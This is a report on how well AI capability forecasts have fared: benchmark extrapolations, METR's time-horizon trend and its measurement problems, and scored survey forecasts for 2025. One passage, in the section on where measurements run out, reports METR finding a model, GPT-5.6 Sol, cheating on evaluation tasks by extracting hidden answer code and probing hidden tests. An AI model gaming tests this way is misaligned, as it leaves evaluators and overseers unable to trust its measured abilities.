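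They addressed both problems by publishing their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promising to check them on later models. By September they had 20 new models to test, from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model in the original fit. The formulas extrapolated accurately on the tasks with sudden jumps. On school mathematics problems, the forecasts were reasonable when the models worked in steps and "a bit off" when they answered directly. In both cases, the components still predicted performance better than compute did.

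These registered predictions are better evidence than the original holdout, though four months is a short test period. They also address the easier of the two prediction tasks. The formulas need a new model's scores on common benchmarks to estimate its scores on others, so nobody could have used them in May to predict how good Llama 3.1 405B would be before it was tested.

### From release dates to frontier scores

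Pimpale and colleagues wanted to forecast models that didn't exist yet, and to predict the frontier, meaning the best score so far. Earlier studies had mostly predicted the average model. By 2025 the leading companies had largely stopped publishing their training compute, but release dates were still public.

They compared six ways to predict a model's benchmark score. Two predict it directly from release date or compute. The other four first predict an intermediate measure of general capability, then use that to predict the score. The measure is either the first principal component of the model's other benchmark scores or its Elo rating from visitors' votes on LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena.

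The backtest used 38 open models with scores on six benchmarks, mostly question-and-answer tests. A two-step path worked like this:

1. Sort the models by release date and divide them into four groups of roughly equal size.
2. Fit the path to the first group and predict the second. Then fit it to the first two groups and predict the third, and finally fit it to the first three and predict the fourth.
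3. In each fit, draw a straight line from date or compute to the intermediate measure, using only frontier models.
4. Fit an S-curve from that measure to the benchmark score, using all the models.
5. Measure the error on the frontier models in the group being predicted, and skip the group if it has none.

The errors are on a scale where 1 is a perfect benchmark score, so 0.082 means 8.2 percentage points.

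| Path | RMSE on frontier models |
|---|---|
| Date → principal component → score | 0.082 |
| Date → Elo → score | 0.095 |
| Compute → principal component → score | 0.105 |
| Compute → score | 0.119 |
| Date → score | 0.125 |
| Compute → Elo → score | 0.197 |

The path through the principal component has a skill of about 0.34, and the path through Elo has a skill of about 0.24, relative to a "same trend" baseline that uses the direct path from date.

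Date can predict better than compute even though waiting doesn't improve a model. But in a separate test on all the models, date was the worst predictor, with an error of 0.146 against 0.102 for compute. Developers release small models alongside large ones, so models released around the same time can score very differently. For example, Llama 3.2 1B came out a few days after the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, but scored 0.17 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.56 for the larger model.

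Looking only at frontier models removes most of this variation in size. The remaining variation is progress over time, and release date captures more of it than compute does. Llama 3 8B took slightly less compute to train than Llama 2 70B, but it came out nine months later and scored 0.36 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.24 for the older model. Release date reflects improvements in data and methods as well as growing budgets, but a forecast based on it assumes that all of these trends will continue at their past pace.

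The comparison between date and compute is also not quite even, because the two kinds of path are scored on partly different models. Pimpale and colleagues define the frontier separately for each input. The date frontier consists of models that no earlier model had beaten, and the compute frontier consists of models that no model with less compute had beaten.

### How much a few frontier models can show

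The errors in the table also rest on very few data points. In Pimpale and colleagues' scores, only four models raised the MMLU-Pro record after January 2024: Qwen1.5-32B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, no later model beat the 0.51 that DeepSeek's 67B model had reached by that January. The difference between 0.082 and 0.095 could therefore easily be luck, and one badly placed line might explain the error of 0.197.

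Some of these benchmarks are a weak test of forecasting because their scores barely changed. The best score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 0.34 in November 2023 to 0.38 in September 2024. A forecast of "no change" would have been within four points throughout, which is half the average error of the best path. That forecast would have done worse on benchmarks where scores changed faster. Pimpale and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

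Some of the data also appears to be wrong. The leaderboard gave Qwen2.5-72B 1% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, although its predecessor had scored 38%. A grading error seems more likely than a real drop in ability. Scores like this affect the forecasts because the S-curve is fitted to all the models.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three agent benchmarks by predicting Elo from release date and benchmark scores from Elo. This method had come second in the backtest, but they chose it because nearly all the leading models had Elo ratings. They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, using the same simple harness for each. METR gave them scores for eight models on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research engineering tasks.

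Two of their models illustrate the method. GPT-4 Turbo, which they date to November 2023, had an Elo rating of 1256 and solved 17.1% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a rating of 1335 and solved 34.2%. At that pace, the best rating would reach about 1409 by January 2026, and an S-curve through the two scores gives 55% at that rating. The published forecast, which used the full set of models, was 54%.

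In this small version the Elo ratings cancel out, and drawing the S-curve directly against the date would give the same 55%. Going through Elo helps only when the two steps use different data, as in the full method, where the line from date to Elo uses the few frontier models and the curve from Elo to score can use all the others.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness, while the best public harness for the same model reached 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made a second forecast that included the highest public results, and predicted a score of 87% for January 2026.

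The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast was 6.1 points too high. The forecasters had warned that their forecast might be too low, because most of their data came from before reasoning models. A forecast of "no change" from 62.2% would have missed by 18.7 points, which gives the published forecast a skill of about 0.67. The forecasters also expected the score to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in 2026, within that interval, although flaws in the benchmark make scores that high hard to interpret.

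The forecast missed by 6.1 points, which looks consistent with the backtest error of 9.5 points for the same path, though this is only one outcome. The forecast extended roughly a year beyond its latest data, while some of the backtest's test windows lasted only about two months. Errors normally grow with the horizon, so the forecast did somewhat better than the backtest gave reason to expect.

The move from question-and-answer tests to agent tasks weakens the comparison further. The backtest used scores from one leaderboard that ran every model the same way. Agent scores depend heavily on the harness, and the 29-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about three times the backtest error. The 87% forecast therefore partly predicts how much effort people would put into harnesses.

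Errors in percentage points can be compared across benchmarks only if the scores are changing at similar speeds. Between January and March 2026 the forecast rose from 87% to 90%, so a miss of 6.1 points means it was roughly three months early. Around 50%, where the S-curve is steepest, being three months early would have produced an error of about 11 points. On GPQA, where the best score rose by four points in ten months, the error would have been very small.

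The other two forecasts are harder to judge. For Cybench in January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 55% with the simple harness and 66% with the best public results. They attributed the small gap to how little work had gone into Cybench harnesses so far. A score well above 66% could therefore mean either that models had improved faster than expected or that people had put more work into harnesses.

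For RE-Bench, they forecast a score of 0.73 in January 2026 and expected models to match the expert baseline of 1 around December. The 95% interval for matching the baseline runs from August 2025 to May 2033. Such a wide interval is reasonable with only eight data points, but almost any plausible outcome would fall inside it, so a correct forecast would be weak evidence for the method.

### Backtests that include reasoning models

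Most of the models in these studies predate reasoning models, so the results can't show whether the methods still work when developers change how they train. Two backtests from 2026 cover the shift to reasoning models.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a base model's score can go after further training, given the compute spent on the base model. For each benchmark, they drew an S-curve that 98% of models should fall below. They divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next.

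On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the S-curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is loose, because at 96% twice as many models beat the curve as intended, and the share can't miss by more than two points on the high side. Comparing the S-curve with a flat line that ignores compute is a fairer test. Over all six benchmarks, the average gap between actual and intended coverage was 2.2 points for the S-curve and 3.6 for the flat line, a skill of about 0.39. With the standard penalty for forecasts of this kind, the skill is only about 0.21.

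The clearest failure was MATH Level 5, where new models beat the old curve too often. Zhang and colleagues then tested about 2,400 more open models, released up to March 2026, including the newer Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families. The curves from the leaderboard still marked the upper limit fairly well on most benchmarks, but again not on MATH Level 5. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose over the whole period from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

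The measure of compute covers only initial training, so it leaves out the compute developers use to teach a model to reason. It makes sense that the old curves failed where that later training helps most. The backtests also checked each period's curve only within the range of compute it had been fitted to. The results therefore support predictions about newer models within that range, but provide little evidence about models trained with more compute.

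*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a backtest that moves forward half a year at a time. At each step, the researchers took the tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. They had a language model compare how newer models and the older models solved those tasks. They used these comparisons to predict each new model's ability on harder, held-out tasks.

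For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26. A baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models had an error of 1.37, so the predictions had a skill of 0.81. But that baseline assumes no progress, and a simple trend line would have been harder to beat.

The method failed badly when reasoning models first appeared. In mathematics in early 2025, its error was 6.20 for the five new reasoning models, all of which it underestimated, and 0.24 for the three other new models. Hiding the reasoning models' written reasoning from the judge roughly halved the error, so the extra text was only part of the problem. Across mathematics and science, the method did no better than the baseline in four of the ten half-year tests, including mathematics in early 2026.

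*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) appears to find the opposite. Its method predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from the scores it already has, and is more accurate for reasoning models than for others, probably because its data already contained plenty of reasoning models to compare them with. In a test over time, predictions for newer models improved when the data included recent models and not just the oldest third. A forecaster in late 2024, by contrast, would have had almost no reasoning models to learn from.

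## Extending a trend line: the record of METR's time horizon

Benchmark scores can't rise above 100%, so a trend line through them is of little use once the best models get close. A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, which has no upper limit. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters have extended that line ever since, and METR has kept measuring new models, so the extended line can be compared with later results.

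### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours has a length of two hours. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher usually estimates its length. The suite METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours.

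Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, separately for each model:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p is the model's chance of success, and h and β are estimated from the data. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The larger β is, the faster success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. With the same horizon but a β of 0.5, tasks would have to be as short as seven and a half minutes for the model to succeed on 80% of them.

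This is the same kind of S-curve that Epoch uses for its capability index, except that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long the task takes a person. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long a model works on its own. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of h against release date and draw a straight line through the models that led the field when they came out. If the line is

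log₂ h = a + b × date

then h doubles every 1/b days.

### Three doubling times from one dataset

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with the current one, adding 73 and removing 15. It published doubling times in days for both suites, with 95% intervals for some.

| Models released since | Original suite | New suite | Growth in a year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
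| 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17 times |

The three rates for the new suite differ only in where the line starts, but they give very different forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite. From there, the horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in July 2028 at the slowest rate, September 2027 at the middle rate and February 2027 at the fastest.

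Changing the tasks also changed the trend, even with the same models. Progress since 2023 looks about a quarter faster on the new suite than on the old one. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The close agreement in the first row of the table is partly due to METR reusing the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it couldn't easily rerun.

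The longer-run rates have so far changed little as more data have come in. Poleg's public dashboard of METR's results file shows fitted doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, with models up to April 2026.

### Testing the line on later models

The seven-month doubling trend has had one reasonably long test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 and among the newest models when METR published the original paper, had a horizon of 56 minutes on the original suite. Growth at the published rate over the nine months to Opus 4.5 gives a forecast of about 136 minutes, but METR measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same suite. The forecast was too low by a factor of about two, while a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of five. Measured in doublings, the trend forecast's skill was a little over 0.5.

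The paper had warned that growth might have sped up since 2024, and this result supports that. A shorter test, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, might show whether the faster rates predict better. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5, and METR estimates that Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes.

| Rate used from Opus 4.5 | Forecast, minutes | Shortfall, in doublings |
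|---|---|---|
| No change | 320 | 1.17 |
| Doubling every 196 days | 414 | 0.80 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 471 | 0.61 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 565 | 0.35 |

The forecast based on the fastest rate comes closest, with a skill of about 0.7 relative to a forecast of no change, while the slowest rate has a skill of 0.3. But the two forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.4, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements.

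The interval around Opus 4.5 alone runs from 170 to 729 minutes. METR gets such intervals by bootstrapping, or repeating the calculation on random resamples of the tasks and attempts. The 89-day forecast is 300 minutes starting from 170, and 1,287 starting from 729. The outcome is even less certain. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why her forecast of horizons already looked too low, and gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Both point forecasts are inside that interval, and "no change" is right at its edge.

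These intervals somewhat overstate the uncertainty in comparing the two models, because both took the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy eight-hour tasks, both horizons will be too long. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, says that using the same tasks makes the errors in comparisons "a bit smaller", but that there is still little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

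The starting point in the table is also slightly out of date. In March 2026 METR fixed its fitting code, which had mistakenly penalised steep curves. For strong models, the penalty pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks, and removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 does not. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, the 89-day forecast would fall to 452 minutes.

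One way to avoid this problem is to start from GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, wrote after the correction that the time horizon of Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader. Starting from about six hours in mid-December, the fast rate gives 9.3 hours for Opus 4.6 and the slow rate gives 7.3. METR measured 12, so the fast rate is again closer. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the recent acceleration is real or a statistical artefact.

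If both rates are extended from Opus 4.5, their forecasts differ by a factor of four after about 11 months. In October 2026, the slow forecast is about 17 hours and the fast one about 67. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this suite, so even after that wait, the suite can't be used to choose between the two forecasts.

### Four curves that fit the past

A constant doubling time is an assumption. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results, covering models up to GPT-5.2, compared four ways ability might change over time. The first was METR's straight line, under which the horizon grows exponentially. The second and third, a quadratic curve and a power law, bent upwards, so each doubling took less time than the last. The fourth curve levelled off.

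All four curves fitted the data about equally well, each with a Brier score of 0.067, but their forecasts were very different. The curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the others all reach any length eventually. An equal mix of the two upward-bending curves gave an average date of about April 2031 for a horizon of 125 years at 80% success, a threshold used in some forecasts of automated programming. The straight line reached that threshold roughly 1.7 years later.

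The similarity of the fits is unsurprising. The analysis scored the curves on how well they accounted for individual attempts at tasks, and it allowed each model to sit above or below the curve, which can compensate for most of the misfit from a wrong shape. A backtest would be a more demanding test of the curves.

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019, and that some of the curves would probably fit the earlier models badly. When the reanalysis was extended to those models, the curves still fitted about equally well, although the early models put a kink in the trend that no single smooth curve fitted well. METR bases its case for the exponential on a comparison using models up to March 2025, in which the exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola or a straight line through the horizons themselves. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because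 the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. That sensitivity is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

The opposite assumption, that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, is just as hard to check. The argument for it is that an AI that could do anything a person can would arguably have an infinite time horizon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes this assumption in its model. According to the same author at METR, changing only the parameter that sets how much each successive doubling speeds up can move the group's forecast date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

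### Predicting a horizon from ECI

METR takes at least a week or two to evaluate a model, so some people first estimate the model's time horizon from other benchmarks. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that a gain of about five points on Epoch's index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The index has recently risen about 15 points a year, which implies a doubling every four months, close to METR's rate since 2023.

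In February 2026, a forecaster used this approach to predict the horizons of Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex:

1. Add four newer benchmarks to Epoch's data and re-estimate every model's capability.
2. Fit a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using eight models from 2025 that METR had already measured.
3. Estimate the capability of the two new models from the three or four scores available for each, and read their horizons off the line.

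In an informal poll, the forecaster's followers had guessed an average of 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 for Codex. The index-based prediction for Codex was close to the poll average, but the one for Opus was far higher, largely because of Opus's score on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic had published the results that made Opus look best, and guessed about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

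METR estimated 12 hours for Opus and about 6.5 hours for Codex, the latter according to the technology site Aigazine. The index had correctly put Opus well ahead, but the forecaster's adjustment removed most of that lead. When Google published benchmark scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the forecaster refitted everything, and the new fit rated ARC-AGI-2 as easier and SWE-Bench Pro as harder. This moved Codex slightly ahead of Opus on the index, contrary to METR's estimates, although neither model had any new scores.

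Two models are too few to judge the method, but the reversal shows how fragile the prediction is when a new model has only a few published scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the only benchmark both models had been tested on, Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%.

Naam calculates that extending the rule to newer models gives time horizons 33 times as long as the tasks that models complete at 80% success inside OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's data before making the comparison.

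### Long tasks and human times

Critics of the time horizon disagree about whether its level, its slope, or both are wrong. The slope matters more for forecasting growth.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes its testers as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR accepts that they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, but the doubling time is unaffected.

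A bias in METR's estimates of task length changes the measured doubling time if it grows with the length of the task. Suppose METR's estimate is proportional to the true length raised to the power 1.1. The slope of the trend line is then 10% too steep, and a measured doubling time of 100 days should be 110.

METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the other 26. Where METR had both an estimate and a measured time, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. With errors that large, the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated. A rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to about seven and a half, though METR says it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60% for frontier models.

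The METR staff member who wrote the defence argues that errors like these hardly affect the long-run trend, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. He concedes that the 2025 acceleration is less certain. His colleague Tom Cunningham had pointed out that a systematic error in the long tasks, most of which have no human completion times, would distort that part of the trend.

Horizons are more sensitive to human times under some other definitions. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon as the point where a model's performance crosses that of the human testers. Assuming that better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks cuts Opus 4.5's horizon to 35.9 minutes. The same assumption has much less effect on the estimated date when models match people, which moves from early to late 2026.

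### Public tasks

About 15% of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. METR recalculated the horizons without those tasks, and most changed by no more than 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 had never completed, and success rates on three others rose from between 25% and 50% to at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks Opus 4.6 is just good at optimisation problems like these.

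Even so, a few tasks can reverse the result of the test from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Without the public tasks, the outcome is 431 minutes, close to the slow forecast of 414 and well below the fast forecast of 565.

Keeping tasks private doesn't fully solve the problem. Any task that a computer can mark can also be used for training, and developers train their models on large numbers of such tasks. A model may therefore improve faster at METR's kind of task than at other work, even if its developers have never seen METR's tasks. METR also tends to build tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two, and a METR author acknowledges that this could bias the selection.

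### The effect of the logistic fit

The logistic curve can give strange results near the edge of the data. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR counted all of those failures as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there is little data on long tasks to offset this effect.

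Other reasonable curves give time horizons for Opus 4.6 that vary by a factor of about 1.5. When METR hid whole families of similar tasks and predicted the results, the most accurate version gave every model the same slope.

This matters more over short periods than long ones. Between GPT-4 in March 2023, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 138 days. Dividing the Opus 4.6 figure by 1.5 raises the doubling time only to 149 days. But a factor of 1.5 equals half of the increase, measured in doublings, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

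A deeper problem is METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, using results for 26 models. The curve is close to the line except between two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for models. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

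This may explain part of the apparent acceleration since 2024. The horizon rose from about five or six minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later, and most of that increase was across the flat stretch. Beyond that stretch, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon on the new suite doubled about every 113 days, which is slower than the 89-day rate but still much faster than the long-run trend.

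### Where the measurements run out

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. A model's time horizon is well defined only if the model fails enough of the tasks in the suite, and the newest models fail very few.

The next model showed another limit. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. The horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

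| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every 89 days, that is more than a year of progress. Extending the line from Opus 4.6 to the date of the evaluation gives 20 hours at the slow rate and 36 hours at the fast one. Both are between the first two figures in the table.

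METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but because the judgement relies partly on the trend, it can't be used to test the trend.

METR has since looked for acceleration in other data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a report that METR published on 5 November, after more than two months with access to Anthropic's internal records. On Anthropic's capability index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so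 outsiders can't properly examine the estimate.

On 20 November METR published new capability measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

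The longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but the times people need to complete them are again estimates. Changing the tasks in January altered the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, even though most of the old tasks stayed in the suite. A forecaster who adds the new results to the old trend line therefore needs results from models tested on both sets of tasks, to separate a change in the models from a change in the test.

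## Forecasts recorded in advance and scored later

In a recorded forecast, someone publishes a prediction before anyone knows the outcome and scores it afterwards. This prevents the leaks that affect backtests, such as the use of revised data or knowledge of the answer.

But when a person makes an accurate forecast, its accuracy doesn't show which signal was useful. A trend line uses one series of numbers, whereas a person may combine a benchmark score with rumours about the next model and a guess about what companies will choose to publish. People can also agree about future scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize. A crucial difference between their timelines for advanced AI is how far they trust benchmarks as a proxy for it.

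### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Respondents to the AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* predicted where five benchmarks and several other measures would stand at the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) count 421 respondents after filtering.

The organisers recruited mainly through X and a monthly newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction. Because the respondents already expected fast progress, their median doesn't represent the views of AI researchers in general.

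The last column of the table gives the skill score, measured against a forecast of "no change" from the starting value.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
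| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | −4.6 |

Some of these skills depend heavily on the starting value. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. Its skill of 0.23 uses a starting value of 71.7%, which OpenAI reported for its model o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open. With a starting value of 55%, the best score when the survey began, the skill is 0.73. Binksmith and colleagues didn't accept o3's figure because they understood it to be the best of five attempts, and their question allowed only one. The best score they did accept that December was 62%, which gives a skill of 0.62.

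For Cybench, the organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. With 45% as the starting point, the skill falls from 0.57 to 0.46. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, since these could attract scrutiny. Their forecasts were partly about what companies would publish, so a low forecast could be wrong even if the respondent had judged the models correctly.

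The trend-based forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues made for January 2026 are a harder baseline than "no change", which was easy to beat because every benchmark score rose that year. They used data from about the time of the survey. They predicted 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, both slightly closer to the outcome than the median forecasts of the survey's 421 respondents. Their prediction of 0.73 on RE-Bench was much further off than the survey's median, though the two forecasts may assume different limits on time and attempts.

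### Before and after o3

The announcement of o3 partway through the survey gives some evidence about which signals respondents used. The model raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%, already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high afterwards. The early respondents therefore expected roughly 10% and the later ones roughly 50%. The nearly perfect 40% comes from pooling the two groups, and a different mix would have changed it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists 138 respondents before the announcement and 275 after. The early group has a skill of about 0.2 from a starting score of 2%, and the later group has a skill of about 0.4 from a starting score of 24%.

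The jump suggests that people rely on published scores and can overreact to a single surprising one. People chose when to respond, so the two groups may differ in other ways. But in Epoch AI's analysis, the writer describes making the same mistake. In May 2025 he expected FrontierMath scores to end the year clearly above 50%, and he now thinks he gave too much weight to o3.

The reasons respondents gave are less informative, because only a few dozen people gave any. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that reasoning models suit programming tasks, some that companies optimise for this benchmark, and some that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. All three are reasons to expect a high score, so the outcome can't show which was right. On RE-Bench, some people forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on its seven tasks, and Epoch AI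 suspects they hadn't considered the maximum.

### Settling the questions

A test can change after a question about it is published. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of its tasks rely on live data from the web. Epoch AI also corrected the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which lowers the skill from 0.85 to 0.74.

The RE-Bench question covered all seven tasks, but the outcome is based on Gemini 3 Pro's results on only five. The FrontierMath forecast started from OpenAI's own figure for o3, while Epoch AI measured the final score. In its tests, o3's best result was closer to 18.7%.

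The organisers' decision about OpenAI's risk ratings was more consequential. They had asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its models' risk rating in each of four areas. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, 40% for persuasion and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI then dropped persuasion from its framework, and the organisers counted the other three as "yes". The median answers for those three have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

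In May 2025, however, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the CBRN question unresolved because OpenAI's new framework rated that risk differently. Without that question, the average score would have been 0.14, which is much better than always forecasting 50%. These questions also concern a company's ratings of its own models, which the company can change for reasons other than what the models can do.

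### Revenue and public concern

Respondents forecast annualised revenue, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The outcome was 1.9 times their median forecast and 6.5 times the "no change" forecast. Because revenue grows by multiplication, it makes sense to compare the errors as ratios, using logarithms. This gives the median forecast a skill of 0.66, compared with 0.44 when errors are measured in dollars.

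Part of the error came from the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the three companies' total at around $6.4 billion at the end of that year. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from $4.7 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which removes nearly half of the error on a log scale.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the survey, writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she thinks she made her forecast of about $17 billion this way, by multiplying the starting value she was given. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold from the corrected starting value.

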